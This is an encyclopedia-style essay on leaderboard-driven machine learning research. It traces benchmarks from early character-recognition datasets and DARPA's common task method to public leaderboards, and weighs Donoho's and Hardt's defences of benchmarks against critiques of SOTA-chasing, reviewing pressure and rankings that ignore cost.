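# State-of-the-art chasing and leaderboard-driven research in machine learning

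## What a leaderboard is and how machine learning came to rely on them

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Researchers mostly compare their methods by running them on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models or methods by benchmark score, and the best score reported so far is the state of the art, or SOTA. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of benchmarking, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) borrow the phrase "iron rule" for the convention of justifying a new algorithm largely by showing that it outperforms the state of the art on a relevant benchmark.

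### From a model to a rank

Suppose a museum has 10,000 photographs of birds from ten species, and an expert has labelled each with its species. The organisers of a benchmark randomly assign 8,000 photographs to a training set, 1,000 to a validation set and 1,000 to a test set. A program, or model, learns from the training set by adjusting its internal numbers until its guesses match the labels. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of their model and choose one. They keep the test set out of training and use it only to measure performance.

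Team A trains three versions that differ in one setting, such as model size. They label 861, 884 and 870 pictures correctly on the validation set, and the team keeps the second. Its 88.4% is probably a little too high, since the team picked the highest-scoring version and some of its lead may be luck. So the team runs that version on the test pictures, whose labels the organisers have kept private, and uploads 1,000 guesses. The organisers' software finds 876 matches. Team A's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right, is therefore 87.6%, which puts it in third place.

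| Rank | Team | Correct out of 1,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 881 | 88.1% |
| 2 | C | 879 | 87.9% |
| 3 | A | 876 | 87.6% |
| 4 | D | 850 | 85.0% |

The state of the art is 88.1%. If Team A now adjusts its model, uploads again and gets 883 right, it moves to the top and can report a new state of the art, on the strength of two photographs. (Many benchmarks are looser than this. Their makers publish the test labels along with everything else, and researchers score themselves.)

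Nobody cares about those 1,000 birds in particular. The score matters as an estimate of how the model would do on new pictures, and Freiesleben and Zezulka set out when it is a good one. They write the measured error of a model $f$ as

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $D_e$ is the test set, $x_i$ a picture, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, Team A's first upload has an error of 0.124, and accuracy is one minus that. The quantity of interest is the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, the average penalty over all the pictures that might have come from the same source. Three conditions together are enough to let the first number stand in for the second: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from a single distribution, and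 there are enough of them. Weaker versions will sometimes do. But Team A's second upload already strains the first condition, because the team had seen a test score before it decided what to change.

Critics and defenders of leaderboards use several terms for ways a score can mislead. Overfitting means doing better on particular data than on new data of the same kind. A model that has memorised its training pictures and fails on fresh ones has overfitted to the training set, and the test set exists to expose this. Adaptive overfitting is overfitting to the test set itself, which happens when earlier scores on it guide later choices. Contamination means that the model's training data contains test examples or close copies of them. It became hard to avoid once developers began training language models on text scraped from the web. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of benchmarking,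 mentions a dataset commonly used to train such models that contained evaluation examples from GLUE, a well-known language benchmark.

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so high that it no longer separates them. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, which amounts to about 13 errors on its 10,000 test images.

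Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. The bird benchmark could satisfy all three statistical conditions and still be poor evidence that a model can recognise birds, if every heron in the collection stands in water and the model has learned to detect water instead. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general principle as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that measurements $M(F)$ on a set of models $F$ support a conclusion $I$ only together with some assumptions $A$. The three conditions are enough for a conclusion about more pictures from the same museum. A conclusion about progress in image recognition at large needs further assumptions that careful sampling cannot supply, such as that gains on this collection carry over to others.

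### Shared data and the common task method

Around 1960, several American laboratories were writing programs to read handwritten characters, and each tested its program on its own samples. Bill Highleyman and his colleague Kamentsky at Bell Labs built a scanner that recorded handwriting on punch cards, and had 50 people write out the 26 letters and ten digits, for a total of 1,800 characters. They then tested other researchers' methods on this data. Orr and Kang recount that one such method, which Bledsoe and Browning had reported to be 78.4% accurate on hand-printed characters, was 19.6% accurate on the new data.

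Other laboratories asked for the cards, and in 1963 Highleyman offered to mail a copy to anyone who would pay for reproduction and postage. He thought a real standard should be "certainly more complete than this data of mine". When Bledsoe retested his method, he trained it on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other ten. Orr and Kang believe this is the first documented split between training and test data.

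The practice became general only after funders lost confidence in the field. Liberman, in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, begins this history with John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs. Pierce chaired the committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation research. Three years later he published a letter that did even more damage to speech recognition. He wrote that its builders produced elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything from them. He also wrote, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." Jelinek joined IBM in 1972, where his group ran rival algorithms on the same training and test data and scored them with a fixed formula. Liberman considers this a nearly glamour-proof and deceit-proof answer to Pierce's criticism.

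Charles Wayne adopted the idea in 1986, when he started a new speech-recognition programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. All the groups in the programme used the same data and the same automatic metric, so laboratories competed as well as algorithms. Liberman calls this the common task method, and others call it the Common Task Framework. A separate government body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), acted as referee. David Pallett, who led the work there, reported in 1989 that NIST had written a uniform scoring program and coordinated tests in March and October 1987, June 1988 and February 1989. The early participants were BBN, Carnegie Mellon, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and SRI.

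Many researchers resented the frequent testing, which in Liberman's account made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten. Yet Orr and Kang found that some laboratories joined the evaluations without any DARPA money, and researchers began checking their systems against set-aside data every hour. Liberman explains the method's survival mostly by how it helped in managing research. Newcomers could start at once because they had a defined task and the data to attempt it, and participants came to share goals. Most important, DARPA could show sceptics gradual progress and so keep the money coming for decades, even without a hit product. He adds that a very large number of small improvements accumulated until speech recognition and machine translation were workable, without any major breakthrough.

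An obituary of one of the method's founders is bound to be generous to it, but less sympathetic writers agree, at least about the funding. Although Church and Hestness (2019) worry in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that the field has slid into "mindless metrics", they also hold that Wayne could not have got any other sort of programme funded in America at the time. They report that evaluation sections were unusual in language research papers in the early 1990s and standard a decade later.

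The sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, see this as a change in who decides what counts as progress. Most sciences rely on what Koch and Peterson call organic evaluation, in which peers judge a claim over years through review, citation and use, and consider simplicity, explanation and theoretical interest as well as accuracy. DARPA's programme replaced this with formal evaluation, which produced a single number that was available immediately and that outsiders could understand. They argue that the field gave up some of its autonomy to its funders, and that its most dramatic progress came afterwards and largely for that reason.

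### Public boards

Researchers could soon benchmark their algorithms without an outside evaluator. In the late 1980s David Aha, then a graduate student, created the UCI repository, a set of datasets that anyone could download. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, describes how researchers came to use the datasets themselves as benchmarks, fitting their algorithms on the training part, running them on the test part and ranking them by the results.

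The live public ranking arrived with the Netflix Prize in 2006. Netflix released 100 million film ratings and promised $1 million to whoever could beat its recommendation system by 10%. About 40,000 teams entered. A web page showed their scores and their distance from the target, while Netflix kept a test set private so that nobody could tailor a model to it. The winners reached the target in 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms. Orr and Kang report that Netflix never used it, because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering.

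Later leaderboards worked the same way at a larger scale. The ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, ranked programs that sorted photographs into a thousand categories. It became the showcase for deep learning, the family of methods behind nearly all current AI. GLUE, released in 2018, combined nine tests of English language understanding into one average score.

Papers with Code, also from 2018, linked research papers to their software and collected their reported results into a ranking for each task, so a newcomer could look up the state of the art in almost any area of the field. It had 1,500 leaderboards and over 1,000 tasks, according to Coursera, which relies on a blog post by Robert Stojnic, one of the site's creators. Meta, which had bought the site, shut it down in July 2025. The old data remain available but the live rankings are gone, according to *Papers with Code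 · Shutdown record*, a page by CodeSOTA, one of the sites competing to replace it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, added a feed of trending papers, and in June 2026 one of its engineers, Niels Rogge, posting as nielz_r, announced that he was rebuilding the rankings as well. AI agents read the papers and assemble the leaderboards, and he checks the results.

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, launched in 2023, ran openly available language models through a common set of tests and ranked them by average score. Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley started the same year, has no fixed test set. Visitors type in whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site computes a ranking from the votes.

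### Behaviour under a ranking

SOTA-chasing is the standard complaint about leaderboard-driven research. The usual definition, from Church and Kordoni (2022) in *Emerging Trends*, is publishing papers whose scores set a new state of the art but which "contribute little of lasting value to the literature". It doesn't cover papers that set a record and also teach the reader something, and much of the argument is about how many such papers there are.

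The principle behind the complaint is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. Team A's test score is informative if the team wants to know how well its model recognises birds. But if the team wants first place, it will find ways to raise the score, including some that don't make the model better at recognising birds.

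Sociologists use a broader term, reactivity, for any change in people's behaviour caused by being measured or ranked. The classic study, *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007), examined the rankings of American law schools in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* and identified two mechanisms. The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a school's published rank influences the opinions of the lawyers and academics whom the magazine surveys, and their opinions feed into the next rank. The second is commensuration, which converts unlike qualities into a single scale, so that two schools with different purposes appear simply as better and worse. Schools moved money towards whatever the formula counted, and some gamed the figures, for example by giving unemployed graduates temporary jobs. Reactivity need not be harmful, though. The speech researchers who began testing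 their systems every hour were also reacting to measurement, as DARPA had intended.

Critics and defenders of benchmarks therefore agree that leaderboards change what researchers do. In *Position*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks increasingly "organize" research, affecting who can take part and which ideas survive, but they don't call benchmarking a mistake and consider it an unusually effective choice. Hardt, who defends benchmarks, concedes the critics' charges of narrow goals, gaming and overfitting in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems: "All of this is true." He points out, however, that competitive climbing of leaderboards has been the main way the field advances. The two sides disagree about whether this steering does more good than harm, and so about how much of the progress would have happened without it and what researchers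 left unexplored because there was no leaderboard for it.

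## The case for competing on shared benchmarks

Defenders of leaderboards often start by describing research without them. Liberman (2015), in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, quotes John Pierce's verdict that work on a typical speech recognition system had been "an experience, not an experiment". A laboratory could announce that its system worked, but other researchers could not check the claim or find out which part of the system mattered.

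### Why funders asked for a common test

DARPA tried again in the early 1970s, funding speech systems that used the artificial intelligence methods of the day to approach a native speaker's understanding. It judged the project a failure and ended the funding after three years. By Liberman's account, there was no American research funding for speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986. So when Charles Wayne proposed to start again, he needed a programme whose funders could not be misled.

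Wayne's teams took a common test and, when they presented their results, had to explain their methods to DARPA and to each other. This requirement gets less attention than the scoring, but it matters to the defenders' case because scores protect the funder against exaggeration, while the other teams learn something only if they also find out how the winner achieved its score.

Liberman compares two conferences to show how far the habit spread. In 1983 the first Conference on Applied Natural Language Processing had 34 presentations, and none used a published dataset or a formal metric. In 2010 all 274 presentations at the main conference in computational linguistics used published data and published evaluation methods. This change of custom doesn't by itself show that the custom caused any progress. For that he relies on a pattern he reports across many tasks, in which error rates fall by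 a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor set by the task and the quality of the data. A system that starts with 40% errors and loses a tenth of them every year has 36% after one year and about 14% after ten. Someone judging by demonstrations could easily miss a single year's gain, and a funder might well have given up by the third year. A fixed test makes the gain visible, which is why Liberman says that a 1% improvement is a reason to open the champagne.

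According to the abstract of a talk at the 2011 AAAS meeting, a large American science conference, DARPA's evaluations began "as an attempt to ensure against fraud", but their most important effects may have been to lower barriers to entry and speed up communication between researchers.

### Donoho on the field's speed

The statistician David Donoho has used those side effects to explain why machine learning as a whole moves so fast. In 2017 he called the combination of predictive modelling and the common task method the field's "secret sauce", and observed that machine learning had succeeded essentially where people had applied the method systematically. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) broadens the explanation, attributing the past decade's progress to "frictionless reproducibility". This requires shared data, shared code that lets a stranger re-run the whole original experiment,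 and open challenges, meaning public benchmarks with competitors and a leaderboard. "Frictionless" means that anyone can access all of these immediately, without asking permission, with a single line of code.

Donoho argues that shared data, shared code and a challenge are all necessary. Although the Netflix Prize had data and a challenge, teams did not have to share code, so competitors could see that they were losing but couldn't build on the methods that beat them. Much clinical research lacks shared data because patient records are private, so other groups can't run their methods on them. A field with data and code but no challenge can reproduce its results but has no agreed task. Donoho admits that he was reluctant to accept this last point, and that challenges were the one ingredient whose impact he had not foreseen 40 years ago. He now thinks that a single number gives a community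 something to care about and a reason to reproduce each other's work.

When researchers share their data and code and compete on a common benchmark, anyone who hears of a new result can run it within minutes, change one thing, see whether the score goes up and post the new version for a rival to do the same. Papers used to come with only some of their code and data, so anyone reproducing a result had to work out undocumented steps, and a failure could be the fault of either the original work or the attempt to reproduce it. Donoho recalls that experienced researchers came to distrust nearly everyone's results but their own.

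His best example from outside computer science is CASP, a competition to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. It has run roughly every two years since 1994, and entrants improved gradually until DeepMind arrived with far more computing power and won. Freiesleben and Zezulka count the 2024 Nobel Prize for this work as the first for benchmark-driven research. The example is strong because biologists would want to know the shapes of proteins even without a competition.

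However, the theory's explanation of speed relies on comparing fields that differ in many other ways. Machine learning also had enormous investment, and Donoho estimates that the world's computing budget grew perhaps 10,000-fold after smartphones appeared. The journal that published the final version in 2024 printed 16 responses with it. *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists one by Lorena Barba whose title describes the path to frictionless reproducibility as "Still Under Construction".

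A harder problem for Donoho's theory is that most of the largest AI companies stopped sharing their data and models. He complained about this in 2023 but expected open research to narrow the gap. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes new benchmarks for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appearing and being solved "with clockwork regularity". If companies that keep their code private can continue to make rapid progress on public tests, then competition and computing power probably explain more of the speed than Donoho allows, and openness less. This weakens his theory, but not the case for competing on shared benchmarks.

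### What AlexNet settled

The defenders' favourite evidence is the 2012 ImageNet competition. At the time, most computer vision researchers did not believe that the features neural networks learn from raw pixels could match those that experts designed by hand. An old joke was that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chance of acceptance at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Around the time of the competition, the leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. It is hard to argue people out of that position because it is a view about what counts as a good answer.

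Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in the 2012 ImageNet competition under the team name SuperVision. Each program had five guesses per photograph, and a photograph counted as an error if all five were wrong. SuperVision's official error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a team called ISI (ImageNet, 2012). The 15.3% came from a version trained on extra pictures. Using only the supplied data, the network had an error rate of 16.4%, still almost ten points lower than ISI's.

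The gap is more striking because the best entries from ISI and the next two teams, Oxford and a partnership of Xerox and the French institute INRIA, finished within one point of each other. All three teams used refined versions of the same hand-designed approach. ImageNet's own analysis found that the network beat ISI on nearly all the categories, so its win did not depend on a few easy ones.

Researchers could accept this result without accepting the Toronto group's ideas about vision, because the rival teams had entered the same contest under the same rules and the organisers had computed the scores. Defenders of competition have this in mind when they say it can end a dispute. The result ended only part of this one. Critics could still object that a network with a lower error rate gives no insight into how vision works, but that objection became a much weaker reason to reject a paper.

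Donoho points to later research showing that other designs, easier to explain and needing much less computing power, could have produced the same jump in 2012. He thinks that if someone had entered one, the investment might have followed that design instead, and it might have improved just as steadily. He concludes that the competitive system matters more than the particular method that happened to win. But the same research also means that the field spent a decade on a method that was only the best of those submitted.

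### A score in place of a reputation

A reviewer who can't check a claim has to judge it by how plausible it sounds and who is making it. This puts newcomers and anyone with an unfashionable method at a disadvantage. A public score reduces that disadvantage because the scoring program has no access to an entrant's name or career. Readers can also compare two scores in a moment, whereas judging two theories of vision may take years.

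According to Quanta Magazine, DARPA's early speech tests showed in 1987 that state-of-the-art AI could not outperform statistical methods that people dismissed as "dumb". Quanta says this result helped bring on a long decline in AI funding, whereas Liberman credits the same programme with restoring funding for speech research. Both accounts can be true if the tests hurt one approach and helped another. Statistical methods came out ahead despite their lower prestige because everyone was tested on the same recordings.

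The Toronto group was known within machine learning, but its approach was out of favor in computer vision. It also won on a small budget, training its network on two graphics processors in about a week. By 2023, however, Donoho put the computing budgets behind the largest language models at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, far more than any university laboratory could afford. An outsider can still get a fair score for a model, but few can afford to build one that could compete at the top of the best-known leaderboards.

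### Valid scores and valid rankings

The defence so far assumes that benchmark scores are meaningful, but by the ordinary rules of statistics they perhaps shouldn't be. The usual guarantee requires test data that are independent of the model, so statisticians advised researchers to keep the test set locked away. Machine learning researchers published theirs online and reused them for years, and each team studied the previous team's score before choosing what to try next. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes.

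In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) sets out to explain why benchmarks drove progress even though their use broke the rules. Quanta Magazine quotes him describing them as "the mistake that made machine learning." His explanation is that the field relied on the ranking of models, not their exact scores, and the ranking can stay the same even when the scores are considerably distorted.

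Suppose three models for recognising birds have published scores on a widely used test set, and someone then tries them on many new photographs. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| Model | Published accuracy | New photographs, outcome 1 | New photographs, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 78% | 87% |
| Y | 88% | 75% | 88% |
| Z | 85% | 71% | 84% |

In outcome 1, every model does 12 to 14 points worse than its published score. But X is still best and Z still worst, so a researcher who chose X chose correctly. In outcome 2, no published score is off by more than three points, but Y is now better than X, so researchers who relied on the leaderboard chose the wrong model. Less accurate scores can therefore still give a more accurate ranking.

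A little algebra shows what decides between the two. Write a model's published score as $s = a + b$, where $a$ is its accuracy on new pictures and $b$ is the amount by which the test flatters it. For two models,

$$s_X - s_Y = (a_X - a_Y) + (b_X - b_Y).$$

If the test inflates both scores equally, the last bracket is zero and the published gap equals the real gap, however large the inflation. The order can reverse only when the inflation favours the weaker model by more than the real gap. In outcome 1, the test inflates X's score by 12 points and Y's by 13, and the one-point difference hardly matters. In outcome 2, it inflates X's score by three points and Y's by none, and the real gap is only one point.

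Hardt's position assumes that whatever inflates benchmark scores tends to inflate them all by similar amounts. Earlier reuse of test sets might well have had that effect, since researchers borrowed from one another and studied the same test. In the best-known check, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on a newly collected ImageNet test set, but the ranking of the models stayed almost the same.

The kind of research that Liberman and Donoho describe needs only a reliable ranking. A team that tests its system every hour wants to know whether the latest change helped, and it can keep improving the system without ever learning its true error rate. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes this use of a benchmark from measuring the error rate itself, which a hospital or a regulator needs because the best of several models may still be too poor to use. Koyejo also points out that the consequences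 of mistakes fall on different people. A team that follows a misleading ranking usually wastes its own training run, while the people harmed by a system that someone approved too early mostly had no say in the test.

### What the defenders concede

Defenders concede many of the criticisms. Donoho accepts that a set of random tweaks "with no rhyme or reason" can win a close contest through noise, and that competitions do not inevitably produce lasting knowledge. He relies on other researchers to examine the winning code and discard what doesn't hold up, but they can't do this when the winner keeps the code secret. He also worries that leaderboards give little credit to a method that does almost as well with a small fraction of the resources. And researchers neglect older techniques based on decision trees, even for ordinary tables of data, where he thinks they make more sense, perhaps because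 the shared code for deep learning is more convenient.

Hardt agrees with critics that benchmarks give large technology companies a structural advantage and that building them has relied on poorly rewarded labelling work. He also doubts that rankings of today's language models are as stable as ImageNet's were, which does more to weaken his own defence of benchmarks. These models learn from web text, and some have seen much more material resembling the test than others. This raises some models' scores more than others', which can reverse their order. He compares it to ranking a student who crammed for the exam above a better one who didn't, and proposes training every model on the same practice material before testing it. Combining many tasks into one ranking creates a separate problem, because adding a few weak models to some popular benchmarks can change which of the strong ones comes first.

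He has no comparable remedy for models that outperform the people grading them. Using one model to judge another introduces bias, which statisticians can correct for with some human labels. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

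## The case against chasing the state of the art

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critical studies from the previous ten years, with objections ranging from careless data collection to outright gaming. Many of those objections concern the accuracy of scores, but the case against SOTA-chasing would hold even if every score were accurate. Critics claim that researchers who compete for scores learn too little about why their methods work, that the top-ranked model is often not the one people need, and that competition pulls a whole field towards a few datasets and a single kind of method. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a defender of SOTA-chasing can accept one while rejecting the others.

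### Scores without explanations

Church and Kordoni illustrate the loss of insight with Watson, the IBM system that beat the two best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM started in 2006 with a system its engineers had designed for TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search technology. The system was not good enough for *Jeopardy!*, so the engineers spent five years improving it. Church and Kordoni complain that few people remember how IBM won, even though everyone remembers that it did.

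Critics of state-of-the-art chasing would rather see evaluations that answer a question. In 2019 the organisers of MRQA, a shared task on reading comprehension, assembled 18 question-answering datasets and used six each for training, validation and testing. In their call for papers they had mentioned the question of whether skill on one kind of text carries over to another, but in the task itself they put the leaderboard first and congratulated the winners. They could have tried several ways of dividing the same datasets. Crowdworkers had written the questions in some datasets and experts had written them in others, so comparing results across the divisions might have shown which kinds of training transfer.

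TREC is their model of how to do it. Participants sign a form that forbids them to advertise their results, and the overview paper for one of its tracks sorts the entries by type of method. Language models such as BERT did better than other neural networks, which did better than traditional techniques. This is still a ranking, but readers can learn something from it even if they have never heard of the teams.

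Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, look for the same problem inside individual papers. Suppose a team makes five changes to a model and its accuracy rises by two points. In an ablation study, the team would remove the changes one at a time to see which mattered. Without that study, readers may copy all five changes when only one raised the accuracy. The team also appears to have done more than it did, because it can claim five improvements before it has finished testing any of them.

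The critics' best example comes from Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom, who in 2018 re-examined a series of published advances in language modelling that the original papers had attributed to new network designs. Melis and his colleagues tuned the older designs just as carefully, searching for good values of the settings that developers choose before training. A type of network that had hardly changed since 1997 then topped the leaderboard.

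This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the tuning themselves and watched the ranking change. It shows what caused the high scores, but not why the original authors misread them. Lipton and Steinhardt aren't certain what causes such lapses, but they suggest the field's rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers and the rewards for short-term success. They picked their examples by hand, mostly from their own papers and those of researchers they admire, so they can't estimate how common the problem is.

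Many early machine learning papers included a learning curve, which plots a method's accuracy against the number of examples it has learned from. A method that reached 80% after 100 examples looked impressive next to one that needed 10,000. Koch and Peterson report that tables of final scores have largely replaced these curves, removing an incentive to develop methods that need little data. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025) go further in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers* and argue that the tables are irrelevant to knowledge. This seems too strong, since Melis and his colleagues exposed a false explanation by comparing scores.

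In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners made a related complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026), a declaration objecting to AI companies' use of famous unsolved problems as benchmarks. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they regard a solution as a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want. The comparison with SOTA-chasing is limited, because a proof stays true and people can study it for decades, whereas a record score loses most of its interest when someone beats it.

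Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, proposes a different way of working, in which a researcher starts with an idea about how models behave, derives a "signature" that should be visible in real models if the idea is right, and designs an experiment to look for it. His made-up example is a study of "topic inertia", the idea that a language model keeps more closely to the subject of its prompt as the prompt gets longer. The researcher would cut prompts of 10 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) from 200 private documents and measure how similar each model's output is to its prompt. If similarity stayed flat or fell as prompts got longer, that would refute the idea. The control would be the same test on an older kind of network that lacks the mechanism supposedly responsible.

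A university laboratory could afford all of this, but Diaz-Rodriguez expects reviewers would reject the paper because it uses old models and short prompts and does not improve the score on a standard benchmark.

One objection he considers is that researchers can unconsciously adjust a custom-made experiment until it confirms their favourite theory, and a public benchmark gives them less room to do so. He answers that explicit predictions and controls can make targeted experiments just as rigorous. That may be true, but his case study can't show it because its results are hypothetical. His own examples of benchmark-driven engineering include AlexNet and GPT-3, so a defender of benchmarks could reasonably ask what targeted experiments have produced on that scale.

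Yann LeCun gave a blunter reply in 2017, after Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, accepting an award for a ten-year-old paper, compared deep learning to alchemy because its practitioners could not explain why their networks worked. As Koch and Peterson recount, LeCun did not dispute the lack of theory, but said that avoiding a working method only because nobody can explain it yet was like looking for lost keys under a street light when you had dropped them somewhere else. This is a good argument for using methods before anyone understands them, but it doesn't excuse a paper that credits the wrong component, since Melis and his colleagues didn't need a theory to find the mistake.

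### Why reviewers ask for the best score

In 2019 a reviewer for EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, wrote in a three-line report that a paper's main weakness was that its results "do not beat the state of the art models". The computational linguist Anna Rogers begins a blog post with a public complaint about this review. She blames overworked and lazy reviewing for much of the SOTA-chasing in her field. Church and Kordoni agree that the reviewing is bad, but they think the problem starts with the choice of reviewers.

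Their main example is the reviewing system that the Association for Computational Linguistics had recently introduced. It assigned papers largely by software, abolished the subject areas whose chairs used to know the relevant experts, and required all authors, including students, to review. Authors could no longer count on a reviewer who knew the topic or was sympathetic to the approach, so they needed an argument that would persuade almost anyone. A new record is such an argument, because even a reviewer who knows nothing about grammar can see that 91.2 is higher than 90.8.

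The system received about 3,000 papers in November 2021, roughly ten times as many as EMNLP had in 1999. Church does not accept this volume as an excuse. He assigned the 1999 papers to subcommittees himself, spending about two minutes on each. At that rate, ten people working ten hours each could sort 3,000 papers.

Defenders value the same property of scores because it is fair to outsiders. They can also reply that removing the scores would not make a reviewer who knows nothing about the topic a better judge. Church and Kordoni in fact propose changes to reviewing: restoring the subject areas and recruiting reviewers from among the authors a paper cites.

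Their account draws on long experience of running conferences and does not compare reviewers' decisions. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) adds a little evidence from interviews with eight computer science researchers. All three who worked on language technology said reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the state of the art. Those who worked on human-computer interaction, or on systems and privacy, reported no such pressure. One participant said reviewers had asked why a study had not used a larger model, which the researcher's university could not afford to run.

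This fits the idea that a field's publishing customs create the pressure, but can't prove it. Privacy researchers, for instance, can offer reviewers a mathematical proof, unlike most language researchers. Sadeghi and colleagues also acknowledge that eight people are too few to say much about whole fields. Expecting a comparison is also different from rejecting everything that loses it. Melis and his colleagues could expose the weak explanations only because they had made a fair comparison with strong rivals.

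In Lipton and Steinhardt's experience, reviewers also put a premium on technical novelty. If scores alone decided what got published, a team could report that better tuning had given it a record. A team that also needs a new method has a reason to credit that method for the record, even if the gain came from tuning.

### When the best-ranked model is the wrong choice

Someone choosing a model usually cares about more than its accuracy. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) borrow the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a product. They treat both the leaderboard and the person using a model as consumers so that they can compare the two directly, though they admit that this is an odd way to describe a leaderboard. The leaderboard's utility depends only on a model's rank, while a user's utility depends on the model's accuracy, running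 cost, speed and whatever else the user needs.

Suppose a company receives a million emails a month and wants a program to send each one to the right department. Each email it sorts correctly saves five cents. On the public leaderboard for this task, three large models have accuracies of 92%, 91% and 90%, and a small model is fourth with 84%. The small model's developers then spend a year improving it to 89%.

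| Model | Accuracy | Rank | Monthly saving | Monthly running cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best large model | 92% | 1 | $46,000 | $20,000 | $26,000 |
| Small model, old version | 84% | 4 | $42,000 | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Small model, new version | 89% | 4 | $44,500 | $2,000 | $42,500 |

The company gains another $2,500 a month from the new version, which is still in fourth place. If the second large model improved from 91% to 92.1%, it would take first place and its developers could report a new state of the art. But if it cost as much to run as the old leader, it would be worth only $50 a month more to the company than that model, and far less than the small one.

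A leaderboard's utility is therefore a step function of accuracy. It stays flat until a model overtakes the next one and then jumps, whereas the company benefits from every improvement. The company's net benefit is $U = va - c$, where $a$ is accuracy, $c$ is the running cost and $v$ is what it would save by sorting every email correctly, here $50,000. The large model becomes the better choice when

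$$0.92v - 20{,}000 > 0.89v - 2{,}000,$$

that is, when $v$ exceeds $600,000, or 60 cents an email. A hospital sorting urgent messages might well be above that line. No single ranking can suit both organisations, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky don't propose a better formula for everyone. They want leaderboards to require developers to report size, energy use and speed, and to let users re-rank the models by their own priorities.

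The prices here are invented, but the argument assumes only that users never prefer a worse or costlier model when everything else is equal, and that the leaderboard ignores everything except rank on the test. It also applies to robustness and fairness. A developer who makes a model handle unusual inputs better, or serve a minority group as well as everyone else, does not move up the leaderboard unless the test measures that improvement. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, borrow a related point from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for classifying irises, but someone who plans to eat a mushroom will want 99% or more. Averaging the two accuracies into one score hides this difference in what each task requires.

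Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which a simple method scores 78%, an older neural network 81% and the best model 92%. They argue that the leaderboard gives no one a reason to build a lightweight model that scores about 85%. This reasoning is hard to fault, but it doesn't tell us how many useful models were never built. They also observe that most entries on a real leaderboard, for the language task SNLI, were large models scoring above 85%, but that is only a correlation. Large models may simply have been the easiest way to get a good result at the time.

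They also concede that people build cheap models anyway. DistilBERT is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT, the model it is based on, and keeps 97% of BERT's language ability by its developers' measure. Users wanted lower bills, and developers responded without a leaderboard to prompt them. Others have changed the leaderboard itself. *Dynaboard*, a system for testing language models in the cloud, measures memory use, speed and robustness as well as accuracy, and combines them into a score that reflects users' preferences. So the mismatch is a fault in the usual scoring rule, and competition could continue under a better one.

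The harm from this mismatch depends on whether people choose models by rank. In the interviews by Sadeghi and colleagues, seven of the eight researchers relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and seven tested models themselves. One estimated that recommendations accounted for 90% of their use. Seven also wanted leaderboards to show what a model costs.

The "paradox" in the study's title is that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough first filter. The study's own tallies only partly support this. Six participants were sceptical of leaderboards and three used them as a filter, while five had barely known that leaderboards for language models existed and so are unlikely to have depended on them. For this small group, at least, rankings seem to have influenced what reviewers demanded more than which models people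 used.
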